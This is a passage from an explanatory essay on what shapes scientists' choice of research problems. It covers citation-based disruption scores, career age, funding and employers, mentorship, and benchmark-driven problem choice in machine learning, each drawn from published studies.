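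Even with perfect data, the score might not measure disruption. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, show that a paper with only three relevant later citations can count as disruptive. They also found that the countries with the highest share of disruptive papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), compared with 26.9% for China. They suggest that scientists in Iraq and Nigeria may cite local work instead of the international literature. The score is also hard to use for studying problem choice because it depends on what later authors cite. A scientist can take up an entirely new problem and still get a low score because later authors who cite her also cite her predecessors.

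### Older scientists and older references

Individual scientists may also become attached to established work as they age. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study in *Science* by Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans, who followed 12.5 million scholars with at least three publications between 1960 and 2020. The average age of the works a scholar cited rose by about one month for each year of her career. Older scientists combined earlier ideas in more unusual ways, but their papers were less disruptive.

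An increase of one month a year is small, since the average age of a scientist's references would rise by twelve months a year if she cited exactly the same works throughout her career. Over 30 years, the actual increase is about two and a half years, so scientists evidently keep replacing most of their references. Those who stay with a topic may also need to keep citing its founding papers, so their references can get older even if their questions are new.

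The disruption result has the weaknesses already described, but it may not depend entirely on one score. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) tested several related citation measures and found that they also declined as scientists got older, though the disruption measures declined most.

Cui and colleagues think habit is only part of the explanation. Senior scientists spend more time on administration and less on reading, and their audiences expect them to continue the work that made them famous. Senior scientists may also pass their preferences on to younger co-authors, or to strangers whose papers they review.

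Cui and colleagues tested whether older scientists affect a whole country's research by studying the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994. They concluded that it led American scientists to cite older work than British scientists did, but the evidence is weak. Larrègue and Gingras note that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. References had been getting older in both countries well before 1994, and in another database the average age of references for 1995 to 2024 was almost identical, at 10 years in the US and 9.9 in the UK.

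### When a leading scientist dies

Outsiders might avoid a topic because a famous scientist dominates it, or because she has already answered its best questions. An early death removes the scientist but leaves her answers in place, so it can help separate these explanations. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. They died at the peak of their abilities, so their fields were probably not already about to change direction.

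Azoulay and colleagues report that after a scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. The articles by everyone else were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and they drew on different earlier research.

Many of the additional articles came from scientists who had not worked in the field before. Because these scientists had taken up a topic that was new to them, the study is better evidence about problem choice than any count of citations to the canon. But Azoulay and colleagues found that these outsiders often worked on the field's mainstream questions, using ideas from elsewhere.

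After a famous scientist died, outsiders mostly entered fields that were less hostile to outside ideas. A death did less to open a field where the remaining scientists shared a firm view of the subject or had influence over money and publication. Famous scientists may not have kept rivals out deliberately. Their collaborators published less after the death, which probably reduced competition for discoveries, grants and journal space, and this could attract outsiders even if nobody had ever discouraged them. But if outsiders had come only because there was less competition, they should have entered all kinds of fields.

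The average effect was modest. An 8.6% increase would take outsiders from 50 articles a year in a field to about 54, so most outsiders willing to work on the topic were already doing so while its leading scientist was alive.

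## Who sets the agenda in universities and in companies

Reviewers and rivals can make a topic less attractive to a scientist, but an employer can tell her to work on something else. Companies do this more than universities do. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) examines when this is worthwhile.

Economists had usually justified public funding of basic research on the grounds that companies can't keep all the profits from it, because others can use the findings too. Aghion and colleagues argued that there would still be a reason for academic research even if companies could own every idea from the start, because scientists will accept lower pay if they can choose what to work on.

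### When direction is worth its price

In their model, a product such as a drug requires several stages of research and is worth *V* if every stage succeeds, but nothing otherwise. In the simplest version, one scientist works on each stage. She can work on the product, in which case the stage succeeds with probability *p*, or pursue something else that interests her, which does nothing for the product. Nobody, including the scientist, knows which she will prefer until she has studied the results of the previous stage. The chance that she will prefer to work on the product is *α*.

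A university lets her choose and pays her *R*, which is what she could earn in another profession. A company makes her do the useful work whether she likes it or not. Doing the work she likes less is as bad for her as losing *z* in pay, and there is a 1 − *α* chance that she will have to, so the company must pay her *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. At the last stage, the expected payoffs are

company: *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

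university: *αpV* − *R*.

The difference between them is (1 − *α*)(*pV* − *z*), so the company gains from directing the scientist when *pV* is greater than *z*. This condition doesn't depend on how often she would have chosen the useful work herself, because directing her to work she would have chosen anyway makes no difference to her or the company.

At earlier stages, success only brings the right to attempt the next stage. That right is worth less than *V*, and its value falls the further the research is from a product, while *z* stays the same. Freedom can therefore be better at early stages and direction at later ones, but never the other way round.

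Suppose a drug needs three stages and would be worth $2.7 million. Each stage has a 50% chance of success if the scientist does the useful work, and there is a 60% chance that she will want to do it. The university pays her $100,000 per stage. If *z* is $250,000, the company pays her $200,000 per stage.

| Stage | Value of succeeding | Expected payoff in a company | Expected payoff in a university |
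|---|---|---|---|
| Last | $2,700,000 | $1,150,000 | $710,000 |
| Middle | $1,150,000 | $375,000 | $245,000 |
| First | $375,000 | −$12,500 | $12,500 |

We fill in the table from the top, since success at one stage is worth the better of the two payoffs at the next. At every stage, direction raises the chance of success from 30% to 50% and costs an extra $100,000. The improvement is worth $540,000 at the last stage but only $75,000 at the first. A university should therefore do the first stage and a company the other two. If universities didn't exist, nobody would start on the drug, because a company would expect to lose money on the first stage.

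In this example, companies pay twice as much as universities, a much larger gap than the pay cut of about 25% that Stern found biologists would accept in order to publish. If universities pay 25% less, giving scientists freedom is the cheaper way to make progress only if they choose the useful work more than three-quarters of the time. Otherwise, a company could profitably do every stage worth doing. Aghion and colleagues concede that the measured gap is not enormous, but they think it understates the advantage of universities, because Stern's comparison excludes scientists who would never work for a company, and because companies also have to pay managers to direct the work.

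### Why freedom might come first

Aghion and colleagues see a university mainly as a way to make the promise of scientific freedom believable. A company could promise its scientists freedom and pay them less in return, but the scientists would have little reason to believe the promise. Once the company has hired them, it can make more money by directing their work, for instance by buying equipment that suits only the projects it wants. University administrators don't share in any profits, so they have less reason to interfere.

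In a second version of the model, free scientists who work on something other than the product sometimes start a valuable new line of research. A company never lets its scientists pursue these lines because they are too far from a product. Directing scientists then means losing these discoveries as well as giving extra pay, so research should stay in universities for longer. This version predicts that people will develop an idea in fewer directions after a company buys it. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed companies, only one of which changed its main line of business, though they call this evidence suggestive.

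The argument that freedom should come first depends on scientists having similar tastes. The model assumes that everyone working on a stage prefers the same kind of work, so nobody might do the useful part. If tastes were unrelated and a funder could hire hundreds of scientists, about 60% would reliably choose the useful work in the example above. The funder could get the same amount done by hiring fewer scientists and directing them, and whichever option was cheaper would be cheaper at every stage. Real tastes are probably somewhere in between, since most scientists find some kinds of work more fun than others. Aghion and colleagues say that any overlap in tastes is enough for their result.

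*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion and colleagues, 2010) compared these ideas with research on genetically engineered mice. Academics and other public-sector scientists published more and more papers using knock-out mice throughout the 1990s. Companies' patents rose sharply and then fell rapidly after 2002, as we would expect if companies took up projects close to a product and then ran out of them. For Cre-lox mice, public-sector patents rose more steadily than companies' patents and fell more slowly. When academics gained easier access to Cre-lox mice in the natural experiment that Murray and colleagues studied, public-sector research using the mice grew by 47%, and the growth came from papers with new keywords.

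The patterns fit the model, but they are a weak test of it. Companies often have no reason to publish, so the lack of company papers doesn't show what their scientists were studying. The 47% increase shows the effect of easier access, not what the same people would have done under a manager.

### How different the two sectors are

The model's contrast between universities and companies is deliberately exaggerated. Sauermann and Stephan (2011), in *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science*, measured the actual contrast using a 2003 US government survey in which scientists in both settings answered the same questions. Their sample was 5,018 research-active life and physical scientists with PhDs, excluding postdocs.

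| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly does basic research | About 67% | Under 10% |
| Very satisfied with independence | 78% | 51% |
| Considers independence very important | 81% | 61% |
| Considers pay very important | 37% | 47% |
| Published in the past five years | 92% | 62% |
| Applied for a patent in the past five years | 16% | 50% |

The sectors differ most in the type of research they do, and less in independence and publishing. More than half of company scientists are very satisfied with their independence, but satisfaction can depend on what scientists expect as well as how much freedom they have. A chemist who never expected to choose her own topics may be very satisfied if her manager lets her design her own experiments, while a professor may be annoyed that she can't get a grant for her favourite project. Sauermann and Stephan partly dealt with this by adjusting for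 how much scientists value independence, and their main results held.

Research also varies a lot within each sector. In companies, 71% of life scientists had published, compared with 54% of physical scientists. Scientists at larger companies were less satisfied with their independence, as were those at universities that do less research. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012), in *Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?*, report that basic research made up 74% of university research spending in 2003 and 17% of industry research spending. Yet more than a third of scientists were doing applied research in universities or basic research in companies.

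The survey gives some reason to doubt the model. In an extended version of the model, Aghion and colleagues let managers decide how much effort to put into finding out what their scientists should be doing. Managers in this version put in more effort as a product gets closer, which implies that company scientists have less freedom in development than in basic research. Sauermann and Stephan found that company scientists' satisfaction with their independence did not differ significantly by type of research, but few of these scientists did basic research, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

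Higher pay didn't seem to make up for less freedom either. Company scientists earned about $25,000 more on average, but scientists who were more satisfied with their independence generally also earned more. This doesn't refute the model, because the most sought-after scientists can get both money and freedom, and Sauermann and Stephan couldn't compare job offers made to the same person, as Stern did.

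Some of the contrast between the sectors comes from who joins them. Among scientists who had graduated within the past three years, and so had had little time to adapt to their employers, 74% of academics and 60% of company scientists considered independence very important. If companies mostly hire people who don't mind being told what to study, they can direct research without paying much extra.

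### Company money in universities

Companies can also influence academics by paying for their research. The sociologist James Evans found that, if anything, this money broadens what academics study, although the model might lead us to expect it to have a narrowing effect. *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (University of Chicago, 2010) summarizes his study of more than 18,000 articles on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant that biologists use much as they use mice. Evans linked articles that shared themes, methods or citations, and compared the positions of those with different funders.

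Government-funded studies tended to cluster around established topics and theories. Industry-funded studies more often tried new combinations of genes, used new techniques or examined unexplored processes. Evans argued that applicants for government grants have little reason to depart from accepted theories because other scientists decide who gets the money, while a company seeking a profitable discovery doesn't care much whether it fits a theory. He also warned that if the balance moved too far towards industry, science could lose theoretical depth and careful confirmation of earlier results.

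This doesn't necessarily contradict Aghion and colleagues. They predict how many directions people will take a single idea once a company owns it, whereas Evans measured how far academics' work was from the centre of their field. A company could develop one obscure gene very narrowly and still add variety to the field as a whole. But companies may also have sought out academics who already worked on unusual topics. According to AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*, which summarizes a 2006 version of the study, the evidence that industry made academics more exploratory was strong, and the evidence that government funding made them less so was more modest.

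Most biologists at American universities get no research money from companies. In a survey of 1,822 of them at 125 universities, reported in *Patenting, Commercialization, and US Academic Research in the 21st Century* (Barham and Foltz, 2007), 80% had received no industry funding in the previous three years. Industry provided about 5% of research money overall, and the federal government provided 67%. Even biologists with patents rated companies' interest in a topic at only 2.2 out of 5, on average, as a reason for choosing it, compared with 4.7 for curiosity. Biologists without patents rated companies' interest at 1.7.

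Biologists with industry funding spent 49% of their research time on basic research, compared with 76% for those without. Barham and Foltz suspect that companies fund people who already do applied work, rather than drawing academics away from basic questions. Differences between fields support this explanation. Food scientists did little basic research, and half of them had industry funding, compared with only 4% of geneticists.

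Patents seem to matter less. Biologists with patents and those without both spent about 71% of their time on basic research. One reason may be that few biologists earn much from patents. Only about 8% received any licensing income, the median payment among those who did was $5,000, and a single patent earned roughly 90% of the total.

Even if commercial rewards did influence academics, the direction of the effect isn't obvious. In a model by Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler (*Commercial Incentives in Academia*, 2007), the chance to profit from an idea leads a researcher to spend less time on research and more on development, but it can also lead her to choose more basic research projects.

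### Less science in large companies

Some companies once employed many scientists to study questions with no immediate use, as AT&T did at Bell Labs. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that scientists at large American companies in a range of industries published less and less between 1980 and 2006. The value companies got from scientific research also fell, while the value of their technical knowledge, as measured by patents, remained stable.

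Arora and colleagues think changes in publishing habits, such as greater secrecy, are unlikely to be the main reason companies published fewer papers. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version of the study, linked the decline to globalization and to companies working in fewer lines of business. If a chemist discovers an unusual polymer, a company that makes paint, fabrics and medical equipment has more chances to use it than one that makes only paint.

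In Aghion and colleagues' model, companies should leave early research to universities, so this retreat might be a sensible division of labour. But companies also do basic research because it helps them understand and use other people's discoveries, and a company that stops may find it harder to tell which academic results are worth buying. For scientists, the retreat probably means fewer jobs that combine a company's resources with the freedom to ask basic questions. The data end in 2006, so they don't cover the AI laboratories that companies have built since.

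### How free academics are

Real academics often can't work on whatever they like, unlike the free academic in the model. *Twins or Strangers?* (2010), an earlier version of Sauermann and Stephan's study, explains that most depend on funders, and that universities also employ staff scientists on temporary grant money to work on other people's projects. In the study's sample, 26% of the academics were neither tenured nor in line for tenure.

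Grant applications also give funders a form of control that the model leaves out, because it assumes nobody knows in advance what a scientist will want to do. A funder that reads proposals can find scientists who already want to do the work it values, so it gets some of the benefits of directing research without paying extra. This works less well if an unexpected result makes a scientist want to change direction halfway through.

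Government officials can restrict topics more directly, as they have at NIH since 2025. The model suggests that if such limits spread, the scientists who care most about choosing their own topics would have less reason to stay in universities. A company has to pay scientists more for the right to overrule them, but a university that loses its freedom usually has no extra money to offer. Loss of freedom may be one reason why fewer young biomedical researchers expected to stay in academia in early 2025, though funding cuts alone could explain this.

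Scientists can also lose control over a project because somebody else owns what they need for it. Barham and Foltz asked biologists whether the cost of licences or agreements for sharing research materials had held them up, and concluded that such problems were rare. About 10% reported at least some constraint from agreements with companies, and 12% from agreements with other universities. But around half of the biologists said these questions didn't apply to them, and nearly a quarter of the rest reported a constraint for each type of agreement. Some biologists may have answered "not applicable" because they had already avoided projects that required someone else's materials.

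## Do stated reasons match observed choices?

Scientists say in surveys that they choose problems mainly out of enjoyment and curiosity, yet money, tools, rivals and employers all affect what they study. Both can be true, since a scientist can follow her curiosity among the projects she can get funded. We need evidence about scientists themselves, as well as their choices, to find out how much their own taste matters.

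Three explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Scientists in the same position | When rewards change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal taste | Choose different problems | Mostly choose as before |
| Incentives | Choose similar problems | Change topics together |
| Taste learned in training | Choose differently if they had different teachers | Change little themselves, but later generations differ |

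None of these predictions is conclusive. Scientists with the same kind of job have different skills and equipment, so they could choose different problems even if their tastes were identical. Those who ignore a new reward may do so because retraining would take too much time or money.

Incentives can also change what a field studies even if most of its scientists choose problems by taste. Suppose 50 scientists prefer topic A and 50 prefer topic B. In each group, the amount scientists would give up to work on their preferred topic is spread evenly from almost nothing to $100,000 a year. If a funder offers an extra $20,000 a year for work on A, the ten scientists with the weakest preference for B will switch. Research on A grows by a fifth, while the other 90 scientists still work on the topic they prefer.

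### Risk in research and in private life

In *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) surveyed professors at about 150 American universities about both their circumstances and their personalities. Of the 130,785 professors they emailed, 4,357 completed the survey. Each professor rated, from 0 to 10, how risky their research was and how risky their peers would consider it, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. To find which characteristics best predicted this average, the researchers drew a random half of the sample 100 times and recorded which ones a statistical model selected each time.

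Three of the strongest predictors were the share of her time a professor spent raising money, her willingness to take risks in private life, and how much her research generated new hypotheses instead of testing existing ones. The link with private risk-taking suggests that some people bring a general attitude to risk into their work. But the simplest explanation, Myers and colleagues point out, is that some people exaggerate their boldness in both answers.

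Fundraising looks more like a circumstance. Professors who do a lot of it often depend on grants for part of their salary, so a failed project could threaten their income. But a bold professor may need to raise more money for ambitious projects, in which case her taste would explain the fundraising.

Professors who took more risks in their private lives also tended to do more applied work, such as making tools and products for businesses. Generating hypotheses is more typical of basic research, so professors may mean different things when they call a project risky. The scores also measure beliefs rather than observed choices, so a professor who avoids risky projects might still consider her work risky because her grant runs out next year.

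When Myers and Tham varied the terms of hypothetical grants, professors barely changed their plans. The Innovation Growth Lab's abstract of the experiment suggests that a grant's design affects who seeks the money more than what they plan to do with it. Incentives could therefore change what a field studies by attracting different people, even if no one's preferences changed.

### Is research style a personal trait?

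In the slide deck *Death of Renaissance Scientists*, Lingfei Wu describes research style as about 80% personal trait and 20% evolving strategy. The 80% figure does not measure how much of the difference between scientists is explained by stable traits.

The "80%" is roughly the share of scientists who never crossed a cutoff between specialist and generalist. It comes from *The Death of Renaissance Scientist* (2023), which Wu wrote with Risha, Lin and colleagues. The paper sorted publications into 292 fields and classed scientists as specialists if at least half of their papers were in their most common field, and as generalists otherwise. Of 432,085 scientists with ten or more papers, 82% stayed on the same side of that cutoff when the share was recalculated over a moving window of ten papers. In the two datasets on Wu's slides, the figures were 84% and 77%.

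Three invented scientists show what this can miss.

| Scientist | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Goes from ten papers in ten in her main field to five in ten | Unchanged |
| Goes from five papers in ten in her main field to four in ten | Changed |
| Publishes ten papers on immunology, then ten on ecology | Unchanged |

The third scientist leaves her field entirely, but she counts as a specialist throughout because any ten consecutive papers include at least five on the same subject. People with short records also have little chance to change classification under this method. Someone with eleven papers has only two full ten-paper windows, which share nine papers.

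A scientist's style could be stable without being a personal trait. Someone who keeps the same job, equipment and funders for thirty years faces similar incentives throughout, and might stay specialized for that reason. Risha and colleagues also found that the share of generalists fell from about 55% in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s. Universities probably began to select different people, or new conditions pushed the same sort of people to specialize, since people's natural inclination to work broadly is unlikely to have declined in fifty years.

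### Background and choice of topic

Another way to look for differences in taste is to compare scientists from different backgrounds who apply to the same funder under the same rules. In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019) sorted 157,549 applications for NIH's standard research grant into 150 topics by their wording. Of the applications from Black scientists, 37.5% fell into eight topics, many of them about health disparities or ways to help patients directly. NIH funded six of the eight at below-average rates. Overall, it funded 10.7% of applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from white scientists, and topic choice accounted for over 20% of the gap.

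If Black scientists were choosing topics only to win grants, we would expect them to avoid topics that were less likely to be funded, though the penalty may have been too small to notice. In *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data using only first-time applications. NIH funded 8.2% of those on the 15 topics that Black scientists proposed most often and 8.8% of the rest. Reviewers scored the two groups similarly. The difference was mainly because applications on those 15 topics tended to go to NIH institutes that funded a smaller share of the applications they received.

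Black applicants were also more likely than white applicants to work at institutions in the bottom fifth for NIH funding (about 34% compared with 22%). A study of patients in the local community may be easier to do at these institutions than one that needs expensive laboratory equipment.

In *Intersectional inequalities in science* (2022), Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues examined 5.4 million articles with first authors based in the US. In the social sciences and humanities, Black authors wrote disproportionately about racial discrimination and African American culture, Latino authors about immigration, and women about families and gender-based violence. The team had to infer race and gender from names. Few surnames belong to only one racial group, so the team divided each author between groups in proportion to census figures for the surname. This probably makes the differences look smaller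 than they are. If half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and only the Black authors study a topic, the method still counts half of that work as white authors'.

Differences between fields explain some of these patterns, so it helps to compare people in the same field. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed US biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. The pattern also held within narrow areas of invention, so the larger number of women in fields such as gynaecology doesn't fully explain it. Personal experience may have helped some women see problems that men missed. *Patently underrepresented* (2021), an article from Samila's business school, IESE, gives the example of Surbhi Sarna, who drew on her own ovarian cancer scare to invent a better tool for detecting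 cancer.

Inventors also need enough authority to act on their interests. In *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (2020), the same team found that a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of female inventors in an area led to a 1.2-point increase in patents focused on women. But this held only for teams led by women, and the number of such patents didn't rise where more women worked in supporting roles.

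Differences in job security can look like differences in taste too. Koppman and Leahey (2019), in *Who moves to the methodological edge?*, studied sociologists who published with any of three unconventional methods. Men and scholars at top universities were more likely to use them. Koppman and Leahey argue that this is because colleagues readily assume these people are competent, so they can try something unusual without looking ignorant. A woman at a less famous university might like the method just as much but decide it is too risky. In interviews, scholars who had used such methods successfully often said they had first proved they could use conventional ones. But scholars who already did interdisciplinary work were also more likely to use unconventional methods, so interests may matter as well as status.

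### Interests that follow surroundings

The strongest evidence that scientists' tastes in research problems are not fixed comes from a natural experiment. In *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, Truffa and Wong (2025) studied 76 all-male American universities that began admitting women between 1960 and 1990. The universities switched in different years and largely for financial reasons, so the timing had little to do with what their professors wanted to study. After the switch, researchers at these universities published 44% more papers on gender-related topics, such as differences between men and women.

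New staff explain only part of this. In a 2024 version of the paper, Truffa and Wong calculated that the change in the faculty's gender mix accounted for 6% of the increase. Researchers who were there before the switch, most of them men, published 57% more gender-related papers a year. The effect was small in absolute terms, at about one extra paper a year for every 79 additional female students.

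Truffa and Wong ruled out higher research spending in gender-related fields as the cause, so these men don't seem to have taken up the topic to get grants. Some may have become curious through teaching, since the universities also began to offer more courses on gender. Others may have had a practical reason. Psychologists often use undergraduates as research subjects, and within psychology the growth came mostly from experiments. A psychologist at an all-male college might have wanted for years to compare men and women but had no female students to study.

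Scientists can also pick up interests from their funders. In *Research grants, sources of ideas and the effects on academic research*, Hottenrott and Lawson (2013) asked science and engineering groups at German universities where their research ideas came from. Groups that received a larger share of their budget from industry were more likely to get ideas from large companies. Groups with public grants relied more on conferences and scientific publications. Over the next seven years, groups that took ideas from large companies published less and received fewer citations per paper, while those that took ideas from smaller companies obtained more patents.

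An engineer who becomes interested in corrosion while consulting for a steel company could truthfully say that she studies it out of curiosity, though she might never have come across the problem without the contract. But Hottenrott and Lawson's data don't show that the funding came before the interest. A group that already liked industrial problems would find it easier to attract company funding.

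### What students take from their advisers

If biologists all followed their own tastes, it would be odd for so many of them to like the same few genes. They may have learned what to like from the people who trained them. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, tested whether scientists share their advisers' willingness to enter new fields. They described each career with the formula

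*F* ∝ *N*<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of papers a scientist has published and *F* is the number of fields they cover. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and computer science, had a *β* of 0.72, so publishing ten times as many papers took him into about five times as many fields. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a *β* of 0.23, which means that the same increase took him into only 1.7 times as many.

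Among 87,840 scientists, a scientist's *β* tended to resemble their main adviser's. The resemblance was weaker for students whom an adviser took on later in life. Lin and colleagues conclude that scientists pass on their research styles through mentorship, which would make style less of a personal trait than Wu's slides suggest. However, particle physicists mostly train particle physicists, and adviser and student may both have a low *β* because of how their field works.

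Students also choose their advisers. In the 1990s data from *Diversifying history*, a study of history dissertations, women made up about 63% of women's advisees and 35% of men's. Dissertation topics varied with the genders of the adviser and the student. Advisers may have influenced these topics, or students may have chosen advisers who already shared their interests. According to *A genealogical approach to academic success*, doctoral students cite their supervisors more than they cite people outside their academic family. But they may have applied to those supervisors because they were already interested in their work.

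Rewards can strengthen the resemblance without changing anyone's mind, through the kind of selection that O'Connor simulated. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that life scientists whose publications resembled their mentors' were more likely to stay in academia and have trainees of their own. Suppose 50 students take up their adviser's topic and 50 choose another. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second get to run a laboratory, two-thirds of the new laboratory heads will work on inherited topics. All of them could sincerely say that they followed their interests, even though the field's rewards influenced who got a laboratory.

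But copying an adviser closely isn't always the best strategy. The same study found that trainees were less likely to stay in research if their two mentors did similar work. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) measured the distance between students' and mentors' topics using papers that other scientists cited together, and found that students had the most impact at a moderate distance. Those who outdid their mentors tended to do their influential work on the mentor's secondary topics or on new ones.

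Some students also seem to be independent from early on. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) found that the researchers who were most independent after their PhD had written 49% of their doctoral papers with their adviser, compared with 69% for the least independent. The difference could come from the students' personalities or from how much freedom their advisers gave them. This is only indirect evidence about topic choice, because a student can write a paper without her adviser and still work on her adviser's topic.

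Randomly assigning students to advisers would show how much of their taste students learn and how much they bring with them. It would still be hard to tell whether someone chooses a problem out of a taste they acquired because it was rewarded, or simply for the reward, and none of these studies can do so. A biologist who spent her doctorate on a famous gene and published well may now find the gene fascinating, but her papers would look the same if it bored her and she studied it only for her career. If she carried on after funders lost interest, the reason could be real attachment, or it could be that her antibodies and mice are useless for anything else.

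## How problems are chosen in machine learning research

Machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn from examples, can often see what their colleagues will reward, whereas most scientists have to guess. A public leaderboard shows the best score so far on a task, and a researcher who beats that score has a good chance of publishing a paper.

A leaderboard is one part of a benchmark, the field's standard kind of test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the other parts as a learning problem, a dataset divided into training and evaluation examples, and a way of scoring the results. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, programs have to recognize handwritten digits, and their score is the percentage they get right on images they haven't trained on.

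Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences with fixed deadlines. This probably favours projects that produce results quickly, though the effect is inferred from how conferences work, not measured. Computing can also be extremely expensive. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a large language model released that year, cost more than $12 million. Few university groups could afford such a project.

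### How benchmarks took over

Benchmarks began as a way for a funder to check the results of the research it paid for. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this history through interviews, archives and publication counts. In the 1980s, AI researchers were split into rival camps, their systems had disappointed funders, and money was scarce. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed a competition in which teams would test their programs on data they had never seen. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

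The first contest, in 1987, was in speech recognition. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on explicit rules, and the company BBN entered a type of statistical model that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model narrowly won. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach decisively beat the rule-based one.

The competition got an unfashionable method a fair evaluation, which years of argument had failed to do. But DARPA had chosen the problem and divided it into tasks, so the researchers could choose little except how to solve it. One complained that it was like being back in first grade. Benchmarks then spread to other parts of AI, and companies began to sponsor competitions. Koch and Peterson report that a leading score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main conferences.

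### Why researchers improve the leading method

If a paper needs a record score, the safest project is a small change to the method that holds the record. Suppose the record is 90%. A researcher can adjust the leading method, which will probably score about 90.2%, or try a new one, which will probably score about 85%, though its score is much harder to predict. The table uses bell-shaped distributions with standard deviations of 0.5 points for the adjusted method and 3 points for the new one.

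| | Adjust the leading method | Try a new method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating 90% | 66% | 5% |
| Chance of beating 92% | 0.02% | 1% |

In an example with invented numbers, a new method is about 60 times as likely to produce a large advance as an adjustment to the leading method, but a researcher who needs a paper by the next deadline should still make the adjustment. Koch and Peterson make the same argument about careers, and they think it helps explain why AI research narrowed after 2012.

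In 2012, a program called AlexNet won a competition to identify objects in photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. AlexNet was a neural network, which learns by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. Its design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989, but it was far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to grow rapidly in 2013. Research on other methods stagnated, according to Koch and Peterson's estimates of publication rates from 1993 to 2018.

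They call the result a monoculture. However, stagnation here means the number of papers on other methods stayed roughly level while the field grew very quickly. Specialists in those methods may have carried on as before while newcomers chose deep learning. Many of the newcomers may have been responding to the same good news rather than copying one another. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also notes that leading researchers founded a conference devoted to deep learning in 2013, which rewarded people who took up the method with another place to publish.

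Researchers had used benchmarks for 25 years without settling on one method, so benchmarks alone can't explain the narrowing. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were about equally accurate, so researchers could choose between them for other reasons, such as how easy they were to explain. Koch and Peterson argue that this changed when data and computing became plentiful, because neural networks improved with scale more than other methods did. Large technology companies could pay for the data and computing, and had less reason than governments to fund alternatives.

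A benchmark can also make some questions less rewarding without anyone deciding they are unimportant. Machine learning papers used to include graphs of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, so a method that learned from very little data would stand out. Tables showing only final accuracy have largely replaced them. A researcher studying how a program could learn from ten examples instead of ten thousand now has a harder time showing reviewers why her work matters.

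### A few popular datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how much researchers depend on the same datasets. They examined 26,691 papers in 133 areas, such as image generation, using Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links papers to tasks and datasets. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each area and year to show how unequally researchers used the datasets.

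By 2020, the median area had a coefficient of 0.60. An area with five datasets would have this coefficient if researchers had used them 60, 17, 11, 7 and 5 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015. The rise was smaller in research on language, where the statistical model used affected both whether the coefficient rose or fell and by how much.

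Researchers made new datasets for their own tasks, but their colleagues often preferred older ones made for other tasks. In the median area, 62.5% of the datasets had been designed for its own task, yet 57.8% of dataset use in papers was of datasets borrowed from other tasks. Among computer vision areas, the median share of use that was borrowed was 71.9%. Borrowing is often sensible, since a well-known dataset makes results easy to compare and a new one can be expensive to assemble. But it also means that researchers may judge progress by a standard that someone set while working on a different problem.

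Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses. Four of the eight most popular face recognition datasets had no funders other than companies, the US military or the Chinese government. So a funder can influence what researchers work on by releasing a good dataset, without offering them grants. Koch and colleagues did not test whether these institutions' interests changed anyone's choice of problem.

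Their figures are also a better guide to how researchers test their ideas than to which ideas they pursue. One researcher can use a set of photographs to test whether a program is accurate, and another can use the same set to test whether it can explain its answers, just as biologists can use the same protein test to study different diseases. Volunteers and software compile the catalogue, so it misses some papers, though these tend to have had little impact.

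### What papers give as their reasons

Machine learning papers usually begin by explaining why their project is worth doing. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) studied these explanations in 100 highly cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. A team of six read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and recorded the qualities that each sentence presented as desirable.

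| Quality the paper presents as desirable | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Birhane and colleagues found that 68% of the 100 papers they studied mentioned no social need, 17% named one without explaining how the work related to it, 11% partly explained the connection and 4% explained it rigorously. Only two of the papers mentioned that the work might do harm.

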